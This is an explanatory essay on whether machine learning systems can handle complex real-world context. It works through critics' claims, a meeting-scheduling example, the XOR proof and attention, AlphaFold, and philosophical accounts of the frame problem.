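# Why AI systems struggle with complex real-world context, and whether machine learning can overcome it

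## What does it mean to say that AI cannot handle real-world context?

Machine learning is a way of building a computer program by adjusting its numbers to fit examples or rewards, instead of writing its rules by hand. The program this training produces is called a model. Chatbots run on models, as do many systems that banks use to rank suspicious payments. Critics have long held that such programs handle context badly, meaning the facts of a situation that bear on what someone should do. A person arranging a meeting or reading a patient's chart weighs many connected circumstances at once, and critics say an algorithm (a step-by-step procedure that a computer carries out) cannot do this.

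*Essential features in a theory of context for enabling artificial general intelligence* argues that AI researchers define context only loosely, if at all. This is partly why the claim that AI cannot handle real-world context is vague. Three published versions of the claim are based on quite different kinds of failure.

Davenport and Miller (2022), in the MIT Sloan Management Review article *What machines can't do (yet) in real work settings*, drew on 30 case studies of people working alongside AI. In one, a life insurer's system for assessing risk from medical records could not distinguish cancer patients in chemotherapy from pregnant women with morning sickness, because doctors prescribe both groups the same anti-nausea drug. A university's fundraising program, which chose donors and wrote to them, could write to a donor just after a death in the family because it had no record of the death.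 At the clothing retailer Stitch Fix, human stylists read customers' notes, such as "My husband is returning from being stationed overseas", because the recommendation system could not use them. Davenport and Miller concluded that there was no good way to represent broad and nuanced context in algorithms or rules, and that this was unlikely to change soon. They also called the matter a moving target and acknowledged that someone reading the article in 2032 might find them quaintly mistaken.

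Denning and Arquilla (2022) argue in *The context problem in artificial intelligence*, a column in Communications of the ACM, that a network's internal rules stay fixed once training ends and do not adapt to a new situation of use. The network would have to be retrained on data from the new situation, which is too slow for real-time decisions. Their gravest example is the drone strike near Kabul airport in August 2021. By their account, an algorithm that looks for suspicious movement patterns tagged a car as a likely suicide bomber, a human operator authorised the strike, and a family died. The example fits their thesis imperfectly, because they also report that the operator had a doubt but no time to resolve it, so having a human there to read the context did not prevent the deaths. They attribute the weakness to the design of computers, which are fast because everything they need is in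 local data. In their view, this makes machines "context free".

Dey takes a milder view in *What AI Still Cannot Do*, an essay on the limits she expects to matter most in 2026. She thinks it is premature to expect AI to replace human decisions entirely. An image recogniser may identify a dog in a garden or a living room but miss the same dog when it is swimming, because it has learned the surroundings along with the animal. Prescribing a balanced meal in India means weighing what the shops stock, what the family can afford and what its religion permits. For improvement, she looks to models of cause and effect, which are still at an early stage.

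### Training a model, and using it

Judging these claims requires some understanding of how a model works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual method, deep learning. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a number called a weight. During training, the network processes an example, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce any error in the output. In the first stage, pre-training, developers repeat this for weeks or months on billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio. They then refine the model by training it on chosen examples, or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. People put the model to use only after this training, and ordinary use does not change its weights.

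The input changes from one use to the next. The supplied context is the part of the context that the model receives, as text, files or other input. A language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, can take in only a limited amount of input at once. This limit is called its context window, and engineers measure it in tokens (words or pieces of words). Context windows have become large. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes workloads with a context length of more than a million tokens.

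The training distribution is the range of cases from which developers drew the training data, including how often each kind of case occurs. Generalisation means doing well on cases that were not in those data. Every useful model does this to some degree, since hardly any question it receives matches one in its training data word for word. Generalising is harder when a case is out-of-distribution, meaning that it is absent from the training distribution or very rare in it. Dey's swimming dog is such a case, and the lawn is what researchers call a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general.

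Many newer systems are agents, models that act in steps using tools such as files, email or a browser. The software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions is called a harness. Some engineers call it a scaffold, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes how new terms have spread faster than agreement on what they mean. Distinguishing the model from the harness helps explain failures, because an agent may fail because of its harness even when the model is capable of the task.

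Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. When a task has no single correct answer, they often grade it with a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria. But the AI developer Anthropic warns in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that when a leading model fails a task in every one of many attempts, the task is usually broken. A score of zero is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model lacks the ability being tested.

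### A worked case: moving a meeting

Suppose Nadia, who works in London, tells her assistant, an agent with access to her mail and calendar, to move Thursday's one-hour budget review with Tomas to Friday. Her calendar shows two free hours on Friday, from 14:00 to 16:00. It also has an entry that day, "Leo 15:30", which reminds her to collect her son from school but doesn't block the time. Tomas works in Toronto, five hours behind London. He wrote on Monday that he could meet any time from nine on Friday, then wrote an hour later to change nine to ten.

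10:00 in Toronto is 15:00 in London, so 14:00 is too early for Tomas, and 15:00 overlaps with the school pick-up. No hour on Friday works, so a good assistant would tell Nadia that and ask whether someone else can pick up Leo or whether another day would work.

The facts in this example interact, meaning that the effect of one fact on the right answer depends on another. If Tomas were in London, his correction would change nothing, since both free hours fall well after ten. He is in Toronto, so it rules out 14:00, but Friday would still be possible if not for Leo.

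The assistant might book 14:00 because nobody gave it Tomas's correction. He made it by phone, and every message the assistant could read pointed to 14:00. An excellent human secretary with the same inbox would have booked the same hour. The remedy is to give the assistant access to the missing information or get it into the habit of asking. Much office work similarly depends on information that an assistant may not have been given. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* noted that when OpenAI tested models on real job tasks in 2025 with its benchmark GDPval, they seemed to do well when they were given the brief, the data and the requirements, and less well in occupations that depend on connections built up over time. The line between information a model has and information it lacks is less clear for agents, because they can look for information themselves.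 Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes a finance exercise in a newer benchmark, GDPx, that requires the model to search about 2,000 files for what it needs.

If the assistant books 15:00 instead, the more likely explanation is that it read "Leo 15:30" in the supplied context but missed its relevance. Nothing in the entry marks it as a conflict, and checking every calendar entry and old email for a possible bearing on Friday would take too long. Philosophers use the term "frame problem" for the general difficulty of working out what is relevant to an action without examining everything one knows.

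The assistant can also identify the relevant facts but fail to combine them. It might write Nadia a summary that accurately gives the correction, the time difference and the school run, and then confirm 14:00. Both faults appear in tests on office work. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a June 2026 benchmark on which weaker models missed relevant files, while stronger ones missed details that emerge only from piecing several sources together.

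The time difference also depends on the date. Canada and Britain change their clocks on different dates, so for two or three weeks in March and one in autumn, Toronto is four hours behind London instead of the usual five. In those weeks, 10:00 in Toronto is 14:00 in London, and the review fits after all. A model trained on data that nearly always put the cities five hours apart may still subtract five, applying a rule that works for most of its training data to a case where it gives the wrong answer.

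Finally, the assistant may do everything right and find a slot on the following Monday, only for a burst pipe to close the school that morning. No one, including a human secretary, could have predicted this, so it should not count against the assistant.

Most of these failures look the same to Nadia, who sees a wrong hour in the calendar. An experimenter can tell them apart by changing the input and running the case again. If the assistant succeeds once someone pastes in Tomas's correction, it had lacked that fact. If it succeeds after a hint to pay attention to the entry about Leo, it had missed the entry's relevance. If it still fails when given only a clean list of the facts, the fault lies in combining them or in some habit from training, and moving the case to an ordinary week in May helps show which.

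Some benchmarks help separate missing information from a failure to use it. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supplies everything a task requires in the context, yet the best of the ten models in its February 2026 results, GPT-5.1, solved only 23.7% of the tasks, so missing facts cannot explain all the failures. *CLBench-V* (2026), a related benchmark that includes images, sorts failures into finer categories. These include attaching evidence to the wrong person or page, and "prior override", where the model follows what it learned in training although the supplied context contradicts it. The categories come from reading representative bad cases by hand, so they identify kinds of failure but don't give reliable frequencies.

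The critics' own examples also involve different problems. The system lacked a fact about the bereaved donor. The swimming dog was in a situation unlike the training data. Stitch Fix had its customers' notes, but its recommendation system could not use them. The problem in the anti-nausea drug case depends on what the medical records contained. If they also listed a pregnancy, the insurer's system failed to combine two facts. If they did not, a human underwriter with only the same file would have been guessing too.

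### Often fails, or must fail

Critics who say AI "cannot" handle real-world context could be making any of three claims. The weakest is that today's systems often fail when the right answer depends on many connected circumstances. A much stronger claim is that no machine learning system, meaning any program whose parameters are set by training on examples or rewards, will ever handle such cases well, whatever its size or data. The strongest is that no algorithm can, including those nobody has thought of yet.

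Dey makes the weakest claim. Davenport and Miller mostly do too, and their remark about algorithms and rules begins with the word "Today". Denning and Arquilla shift from one version of the claim to another, starting with neural networks that break down outside their training and concluding that machines "cannot sense or read context". In a later column, Denning says there is more to language and human beings than large language models "can possibly master".

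There is good evidence for the weakest version of the claim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current abilities "jagged" because systems do excellently on hard tests but fail at some basic tasks, and it lists unfamiliar interfaces and unusual problems among the persistent difficulties. It leaves open whether these shortcomings will go away. This evidence doesn't show that AI systems must fail, because a failed test shows only how one model performed in one setup on one date, while the stronger claims are about every model that anyone could build.

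The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) wrote that people who say a machine will never do X usually offer no support. He suspected that they were unconsciously generalising from the thousands of machines they had seen, each built for a narrow purpose and useless for a slightly different one. He thought many of the limits came from those machines' small storage. The examples of the context problem have also changed, which is a reason to be cautious about such claims. Johansson (2018), in *Machine Learning Is Bad at Context. Here's How We Fix It*, offered photographs that a program could not recognise as upside down, shrubs that a self-driving car might mistake for people, and sarcasm. By 2022 the examples were a prescription and a grieving donor.

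If the same weakness persisted through bigger models, better data and several different training methods, it would be reasonable to suspect a common cause. Confirming that suspicion would require naming the cause, showing that every learned system shares it, and showing that it produces the failure. Denning and Arquilla name the fixed rules of a trained network as the cause, but they don't show that these rules produce the failure. A fixed rule can respond to new circumstances if they are part of its input. The rule for adding two numbers never changes, and it works for pairs that nobody has added before. Testing is needed to find out whether a given model's weights amount to a rule that general.

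The claim that AI must fail at handling real-world context also needs a standard of comparison. The interesting claim is that algorithms must do worse than competent people who have the same facts. Showing that algorithms must sometimes fail proves little, because people misjudge situations all the time.

Denning and Arquilla base the strongest version of the argument on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that human experts do not act on known rules and, even when they can state a rule, cannot say how they tell when it applies. Turing had considered a similar argument. He agreed that no set of rules could tell a person what to do in every circumstance, such as when a faulty traffic light shows red and green together. But he distinguished rules of conduct, which a person can consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, the laws of nature that govern a person's body whether or not the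 person can state them. The lack of a complete set of rules of conduct does not show that there are no laws of behaviour. Dreyfus's argument applies most strongly to programs in which people had to write down every rule. No one gives a language model a rule that a child's name beside a time may rule out a call with Toronto, so it has to learn this from examples. Denning and Arquilla reply that people never state the most important background knowledge because it is so obvious to them. That is a serious objection, but it assumes that what people leave unstated also leaves no usable trace in what they write and do.

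## Can an algorithm weigh factors whose importance depends on one another?

People who say that no algorithm can handle context are partly right about points systems, which are what they often picture. A points system gives each fact a fixed number of points, adds them up and compares the total with a cut-off. A four-line proof shows where this method fails, but the proof does not apply to the networks behind current models.

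### A rule that no points system can follow

The points system is an additive score. Each fact x counts as 1 if it holds and 0 otherwise, and has a fixed weight w, which may be negative. The answer is yes when the weights of the facts that hold add up to at least a threshold t.

Now take Leo, whose mother Nadia was trying to move a meeting. The plan for Friday's school run is right when exactly one of his parents is going. If neither goes, he waits at the gate, and if both go, one of them has left work for nothing. Let x1 stand for "Nadia is going" and x2 for "his father is going". An additive score that judges every plan correctly must satisfy four conditions:

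- Neither is going, so the answer must be no: 0 < t
- Only Nadia is going, so it must be yes: w1 ≥ t
- Only his father is going, so it must be yes: w2 ≥ t
- Both are going, so it must be no: w1 + w2 < t

Adding the two middle lines gives w1 + w2 ≥ 2t. The first line makes t positive, so 2t is more than t, and so is w1 + w2. But the last line requires w1 + w2 to be less than t. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so training cannot find any.

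Computer scientists call this rule XOR, short for "exclusive or". *The XOR Problem*, a textbook chapter on the proof, counts 16 possible yes-or-no rules for two facts, of which an additive score can follow 14. An additive score can handle the interaction between Tomas's correction and his being in Toronto by giving each fact one point and ruling out 14:00 when the total reaches two. The only two rules it can't follow are XOR and its opposite, in which the effect of one fact reverses depending on the other. Nadia's going helps if Leo's father is staying at work and does harm if he isn't, but a fixed weight always moves the score in the same direction.

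With more facts, an additive score can fail even when each fact always counts in the same direction. Suppose a contract is valid if both partners of a London firm have signed it, or both partners of a Toronto firm, and not otherwise. An extra signature never makes a valid contract invalid. An additive score would give each signature a weight and count the contract as valid when the weights total at least some threshold t. Each firm's pair must reach t, so the four weights must total at least 2t. But one signature from each firm must fall short of t, and the four partners can be split into two such mixed pairs, so the same weights must also total less than 2t, which is impossible.

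Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published the XOR result in 1969 in a book about the perceptron, an early learning machine that computed a single additive score. Their theorems covered only networks with one layer, but according to the chapter, funders took the result as evidence that neural networks in general were a dead end, and the field stalled until 1986.

### Two extra units

One fix is to add the interaction by hand. The formula x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 gives 1 when exactly one parent is going and 0 otherwise, and a statistician who suspects that two facts interact often includes their product in this way. A network can get the same result without anyone supplying the product. It needs two units between the facts and the answer, each an ordinary additive score. The unit h1 fires (gives 1 instead of 0) if x1 + x2 exceeds 0.5, and h2 fires if x1 + x2 exceeds 1.5. The answer is h1 − h2.

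| Nadia going (x1) | Father going (x2) | x1 + x2 | h1 | h2 | Answer (h1 − h2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The network needs its internal thresholds because if h1 and h2 only passed on their sums, the answer would be a sum of sums, which is still an additive score. Many modern networks replace the threshold with a rectified unit, which outputs its sum when that is positive and zero otherwise. *Neural Networks*, a set of teaching notes, explains that such a network behaves like a plain weighted sum as long as the same units stay active, and that its effective weights change when a unit switches on or off.

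In the school run example, r(x1 + x2) − 2·r(x1 + x2 − 1), where r is a rectified unit, also gives the right answer in all four cases. If Leo's father is staying at work, the result rises from 0 to 1 when Nadia goes. If he is going and she goes too, the second unit switches on and the result drops from 1 to 0. The effective weight of Nadia's decision changes from +1 to −1, while the stored numbers stay the same. So a fact's importance can vary even under the fixed rules that Denning and Arquilla object to.

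### How attention sets the weights

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer, the network design that most language models use. A transformer represents each token of its input as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Its central operation, attention, updates each token's vector with information from other tokens.

The model first multiplies each token's vector by three tables of learned numbers, which gives the token three new lists of numbers called its query, key and value. To update a token, the model compares its query with the key of every token available to it. It does this with a dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results to give a score that is higher for a better match. The model then divides each score by the square root of the length of the lists, because long lists tend to produce extreme scores. A function called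 softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the update is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight.

Softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which total 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If different wording in the third item increases its score from 0 to 3, the weights become 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. The first item still scores 2, but its weight has fallen by almost two-thirds because the third item is now a better match. The scores also depend on the input, since the model computes every query and key from the input tokens.

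In the meeting example, when the model updates the token "ten" in Tomas's correction, well-trained weights would give "Toronto" a high score, and the new vector for "ten" would include information about the time zone. The textbook *Machine Learning* (2025) describes how a layer runs several such operations in parallel, each with its own learned tables. One could link times to cities while another links names to calendar entries. The layer then adds the result to the vector it started from, so later layers can still use the original information.

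Each score compares only two tokens, but stacking layers lets a transformer relate more than two. After one layer, each vector mixes information from several tokens, and the next layer compares these mixtures. For example, one layer could join "ten" to "Toronto". A small network like the one for the school run (a transformer has one after each attention step) could turn the pair into 15:00 London time, and a later layer could match that against "Leo 15:30". This example illustrates what the design permits, not what any particular model does. Theorists have also proved some limits on what a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute.

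### A suitable network exists, but will training find it?

Universal approximation theorems generalize this point. In the best-known version, a network with a single layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous function to within any margin of error over a whole bounded range of inputs, provided it has enough units and their response is not a polynomial. Rectified units meet this last condition. So the literal claim that no algorithm can weigh factors whose importance depends on one another is false wherever there is a definite set of facts and a definite right answer.

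The theorems guarantee that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them from the available data or that the network will be small enough to build. Early neural network researchers faced the same problem. *Breaking Through*, a later chapter of the textbook with the XOR proof, points out that one hidden layer is enough to compute parity (whether an odd number of facts hold) for any number of facts. But researchers in 1969 had no widely known way to train such layers. Backpropagation, a method for working out how each weight in the network contributed to an error, caught on only in the 1980s.

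The difficulty grows quickly with the number of facts. Twenty yes-or-no facts make 190 pairs, any of which might interact, and 1,048,576 possible combinations. Records of 10,000 past cases would cover less than 1% of those combinations, even if no two cases were alike. If the right answer for each combination were unrelated to the right answers for the others, neither a person nor a machine could use the records to do better than guess on the rest.

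Parity shows that a network can be capable of computing a rule and still be hard to train. For 20 facts, the school-run network extends to 20 units with thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 19.5, alternately added and subtracted. Those 20 units cover about a million combinations. But if all the combinations are equally likely, someone who knows 19 of the 20 facts still has only an even chance of guessing the answer. A half-trained network that uses only 19 of the facts therefore scores no better than one that uses none, so its errors provide little guidance for training.

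Most real situations are much more orderly than parity. Most pairs of facts don't interact, and those that do tend to recur. For example, the time difference matters to every call between London and Toronto. How well a learned system weighs circumstances depends heavily on whether the examples it learned from contain these regularities, which varies by field.

### Proteins

Predicting a protein's structure means working out how a chain of amino acids folds into a three-dimensional shape, in which the position of each amino acid depends on many of the others. One test case from 2020 had 2,180 amino acids, which gives about 2.4 million possible pairs.

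Every two years, entrants in a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) predict the shapes of proteins from their sequences. Experimenters have worked out these shapes, or are about to, but have not published them. The clear winner in 2020 was AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google DeepMind. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median error in the backbone's position of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms), across 87 protein domains (parts that fold as units). The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

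AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its sequence and those of related proteins. When two amino acids touch, an evolutionary change in one often comes with a compensating change in the other, so pairs that vary together are a clue to the shape. The network keeps a set of numbers for every pair and updates them in 48 successive blocks. Each block works on triangles of amino acids, since the distances from A to B and from B to C limit the distance from A to C. Jumper and colleagues trained extra modules to read out a structure after each block and found that some proteins needed many more blocks than others. One reached its final shape within the first few blocks, while the predicted structure of ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, kept rearranging almost until the last block.

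The field has since moved on to harder versions of the problem. After the 2024 contest, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, called the folding of single domains nearly solved, since the best predictions got no fold wrong. Complexes of several molecules are much harder. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, found that even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the targets to high accuracy. They had expected antibodies bound to their targets to be the hardest, because an antibody and its target have not evolved together and so leave no paired changes to learn from. Mao and Yang (2026), in the Xinhua report *Chinese research team takes several firsts in international protein structure prediction contest*, describe a system that runs several prediction engines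 and picks among their results. It came first in several categories of the 2026 contest, including single proteins and immune complexes, but the ranking doesn't show how accurate its predictions were.

One of the failures in 2024 looks a lot like the context problem. The target was a fragment of a viral protein, cut so that part of its neighbouring section was missing. In the measured structure, the cut end folds back and joins a sheet, but most predictions showed it sticking out as a long helix. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the cut itself changed the shape, and say that current methods respond too little to such cuts. If they are right, most systems predicted the shape the fragment would have had in its usual surroundings.

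### Are proteins too easy a case?

A critic can accept all this and reply that protein folding suits machine learning unusually well because it has plentiful data, fixed rules and a clear score. *Starting at Go* (Rothman, 2023) stresses that AlphaFold was built on decades of experimental work. About 100,000 proteins had known structures by the time of AlphaFold 2, and the same physics governed the training and test proteins. Every prediction can be compared with a measured shape. Weather forecasting, where learned models also do well, has similar advantages, but there is no comparable way to measure how far a manager's decision was from the right one.

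AlphaFold 2 did more than look up similar proteins, though. Its median error was only 1.46 ångströms on 3,144 protein chains that were newer than its training data and were chosen because they had no close match in it.

Of the three advantages, data is the easiest to test separately. RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, folds under the same physics as protein, and CASP scores predictions of its shape in a similar way, but experimenters have measured far fewer RNA structures. *Hierarchical breakdown of RNA structure prediction in CASP16* describes predictions for single RNA molecules that ranged from nearly random to recognisable, while predictions for assemblies of several RNAs mostly had low accuracy. RNA differs from protein in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data.

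A trial by five drug companies comes closer to changing only the data. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that they further trained OpenFold3, an open counterpart of AlphaFold 3, on 20,167 confidential structures of proteins bound to drug-like molecules. The share of 1,056 test structures predicted with high accuracy rose from about a third to more than half. The work has not been peer reviewed, and outside researchers can't freely test the model. If the result holds, many of the original failures came from too few examples rather than an inability to weigh the factors involved.

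This evidence supports the critic's point about data, but it counts against the idea that algorithms can't weigh connected facts. The other two advantages are harder to reproduce in an office. A model can learn from millions of emails about meetings, but customs differ between firms and change over time, and few of those emails record whether moving the meeting was right.

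## How can a system tell what is relevant without checking everything?

AlphaFold 2's designers had worked out which facts it should look at, but nobody did that for Nadia's assistant. Her mailbox might hold 40,000 messages, of which three or four determine whether a budget review can move to Friday, and none is marked as relevant. Finding those few without checking every message is an example of the frame problem in its broad sense. The name originally referred to a much narrower problem in logic, which researchers have largely solved.

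### Saying what stays the same

Early AI researchers wanted to store a machine's knowledge as sentences in formal logic, so that the machine could prove what its actions would do. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who named the frame problem in 1969, tried this with the example of a man who looks up another man's number and telephones him. Their premises covered the telephone book, the dialling and the fact that the other man was at home, but the proof failed because nothing guaranteed that the caller would still have a telephone after looking up the number, or that the other man would still be at home. McCarthy and Hayes had to add both as premises.

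In logic, a frame axiom is a premise that a particular action leaves a particular fact unchanged. Since most actions leave most facts unchanged, a machine needs a frame axiom for nearly every pairing of an action with a fact. With 100 actions and 100 changeable facts, it could need up to 10,000 axioms.

Researchers wanted to replace explicit statements of what each action leaves unchanged with a default rule that a fact stays as it was unless there is reason to think the action changed it. Ordinary logic can't express this rule, because adding a premise there never removes a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of an object that keeps its colour when moved, unless someone moves it into a pot of paint. A machine that has inferred that a red object is still red after a move must be able to withdraw that conclusion when it is told that the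 object was moved into the paint.

New logics made this possible but had their own problems. McCarthy's approach was to prefer whichever course of events broke the default rule least. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published a counterexample, the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at Fred. Anyone would expect the gun to stay loaded and Fred to die, which breaks the default once after the loading, when Fred goes from alive to dead. But the gun could also somehow become unloaded during the wait, leaving Fred alive. That breaks the default once too, so McCarthy's approach gave no reason to prefer the expected story.

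Raymond Reiter's successor state axioms, published in 1991, avoid this by listing what can change each fact. The axiom for the gun says that it is loaded after an action if and only if one of these holds:

- the action was loading it
- it was already loaded, and the action was neither firing nor unloading it

One axiom lists the actions that unload a gun. Waiting isn't on the list, so the gun stays loaded and the shot kills Fred. With a hundred facts and a hundred actions, this approach takes one axiom per fact and one statement per action of when it is possible, or about 200 sentences instead of 10,000.

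The lists have to be complete, though, and two related problems make that hard. The qualification problem is that nobody can write down every condition an action depends on. Turning the key starts a car unless the battery is flat, the tank is empty or a potato is blocking the exhaust pipe. The ramification problem concerns indirect effects. A robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard also moves the spoon in the cup, even if the description of the action mentions only the cup. Logicians can add a law that a container's contents move with it, and a default assumption that nothing unusual is in the way. These additions work when someone has thought of the right law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical frame problem as more or less solved, but the solutions depend on someone already knowing which facts and actions to describe.

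### Three robots and a bomb

Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) introduces the wider problem with a story. A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but doesn't work out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along.

Its designers build a second robot, R1D1, that deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb goes off when R1D1 has just proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls and has started to prove how many times the wheels will turn. The third robot, R2D1, can label implications as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room, ignoring thousands of implications it has found irrelevant, until it blows up too.

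R2D1's failure is the most interesting because the robot correctly sorts relevant implications from irrelevant ones and still runs out of time. Reiter's axioms would not have prevented this, because they imply that the walls keep their colour but give a robot no way to recognise that it needn't consider the colour at all.

Dennett thought that people face the same problem. He can make a turkey sandwich at midnight with hardly a thought, yet he would act differently if told that the turkey was poisoned or the plate was dirty. His behaviour is therefore sensitive to a huge number of facts. Something in him seems to test for these facts, but there is no time to check them one by one, and Dennett offered no solution.

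A learned system might not need to examine a fact to be sensitive to it. A network's output can depend on whether the turkey is poisoned without a separate step to check for poison. The word "poisoned" changes the calculation if it appears in the input, and the network spends no time ruling out poison if it doesn't. Learned systems also differ from Dennett's robots in that someone installed the robots' knowledge. Dennett noted that AI researchers installed knowledge to avoid the problem of learning, and warned that this might be a "dangerous short cut".

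In a sense, a language model does check everything, because standard attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. For a million tokens, that is about half a trillion comparisons each time the model performs the operation. R1D1 was similarly thorough, but it checked its list one item at a time, while computer chips make many comparisons at once. So for information already in the context window, the main difficulty is giving each fact the right weight.

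Searching faster doesn't solve the problem of deciding what is relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a search engine can take a fraction of a second to find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but it is a mystery how anyone would work out that those were the things to search for. An AI agent has this problem whenever it must decide which of thousands of files to open.

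### Fodor's argument from the whole set of beliefs

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought the frame problem threatened any account of thinking as computation. An email about school football fixtures normally has no bearing on a budget review, so no list of relevant topics would include football. But if Leo has an away match on Friday and comes home late, Nadia may be free at 15:00 after all.

His argument, developed over several books from 1983 onwards, goes roughly like this:

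1. Any belief may turn out to bear on any other, so nobody can draw a boundary in advance around the ones that matter.
2. Some judgements depend on the whole set of beliefs. Which of two explanations is simpler, or upsets fewer things one already accepts, depends on what else one believes.
3. A computation works on the particular sentences in front of it, so it can take account of the whole set only by going through it.
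4. Going through everything one believes takes far too long.

If all four are true, people don't settle what to believe by this kind of computation. Fodor called the difficulty "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

One reply is that people often stop checking too early. A novice chess player can see the whole board and still miss what a move will lead to, so it seems unfair to demand perfection of a machine rather than let it use a rough shortcut that sometimes fails. Fodor answered that even a shortcut needs a way to decide what to consider and what to leave out, and that nobody had explained how to do this.

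Learned systems cast doubt on the third premise. A neural network doesn't store its beliefs as separate sentences that it must search. What it has learned is spread across its weights, and every output depends on a very large number of them. No programmer has to draw Fodor's line either, because training determines how strongly each part of an input affects the result. But the first premise still poses a problem. A network can use all its weights on every question and still have learned nothing that connects football with budget reviews. This is one reason some philosophers argue that the frame problem arises for neural networks too.

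The second premise raises a further worry, since a judgement that depends on one's whole set of beliefs requires that set to be reasonably coherent. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) discuss a small transformer trained only on records of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of the board from its internal activity, and when they altered that activity to "flip" a square, its next moves changed to fit the altered board. Yet later work suggested that the network relied on many local rules, some of which conflicted, although their combined result was usually right. One small network can't settle how larger models work, but this one shows that a system may use information from everywhere without a consistent overall picture.

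### Dreyfus and the regress of contexts

Hubert Dreyfus thought that the mistake came earlier, in supposing that people pick out relevant facts at all. One of his targets was Marvin Minsky's proposal to give computers descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, each with a list of the facts that normally matter there. Minsky called these descriptions frames. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, objected that the computer would first have to recognise that it was at a birthday party. His argument can be set out as follows:

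1. To select the relevant facts, a program must know what kind of situation it is in.
2. To recognise the situation, it must select the features that identify it, and which features do so depends on a broader context.
3. Recognising the broader context requires another selection, and so on without end.
4. Skilled people respond sensibly without getting caught in this regress.

Dreyfus concluded that skilled people see what matters in a situation directly, without first gathering neutral facts and working out which ones are relevant. Someone who has learned to find their way around a city sees it differently because of that experience, and feels drawn to the right turning. Someone leaving a room usually just goes out, without thinking about the door as an object with properties. When a learner sees no clear way to respond to a situation, or their response turns out badly, they come to notice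 finer differences between situations.

This account of skill is attractive, and parts of it sound a lot like machine learning. Training also uses bad results to make finer distinctions, and it doesn't need a list of relevant facts. The second premise need not apply to a trained network, because the network can go from an input to a response without first choosing a frame. The regress argument is therefore strong against Minsky's proposal but much weaker against a system that has learned to recognise situations from examples.

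Dreyfus's other objection is harder to dismiss. It concerned two attempts to build machines without detailed internal descriptions of the world. Rodney Brooks's robots responded directly to their sensors, and Phil Agre and David Chapman's program Pengi played a computer game. Dreyfus thought both approaches "finesse rather than solve" the frame problem, because their designers had fixed in advance everything that could be relevant. Nobody does this by hand for a language model, but if the model responds only to cues that were useful in training, its training data have fixed what can be relevant, and much of the objection still applies.

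He also thought that a situation matters to people because of their needs, interests and bodies. A model has no child to collect from school, but this doesn't necessarily make its judgements worse. An assistant needs to work out what matters to Nadia, and a human secretary would do the same without being the one collecting Leo.

These arguments differ, and Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, complained that philosophers had used the term for objections "merely superficially related". A system could act quickly enough to save Dennett's battery and still lack the coherent beliefs in Fodor's argument. It could also do well in familiar situations but fail when the significance of something changes. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, describes the general problem as explaining how "non-magical systems" can be sensitive to relevance that depends on context. He treats moving between contexts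 as a separate problem.

### Letting relevant facts compete

Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars proposed in 2005 that a system can find what is relevant without a central process searching for it. They drew on global workspace theory, Baars's account of how the brain combines the work of many specialised processes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their proposal distributes the task across these processes, which run in parallel. The most relevant contributions reach a shared workspace, where they become available to all the other processes.

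In Nadia's case, the idea of meeting at 15:00 on Friday might enter the workspace. A process that handles the school run responds strongly, while one that handles holiday bookings does nothing. The school run wins the competition and enters the workspace, where other processes can respond to it, perhaps including one that stores information about Leo's football match. The whole store of knowledge gets a chance to contribute without any single process going through it all, which directly answers Fodor's third premise.

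A critic can reply that each specialist must still detect when it has something useful to add, and that the system needs a sensible way to compare the specialists' claims. These are still relevance problems, though smaller ones that may be easier to learn. Analogies are a hard case because, as Fodor stressed, they can connect areas that nobody had thought were related, and it isn't obvious which specialist would detect the connection.

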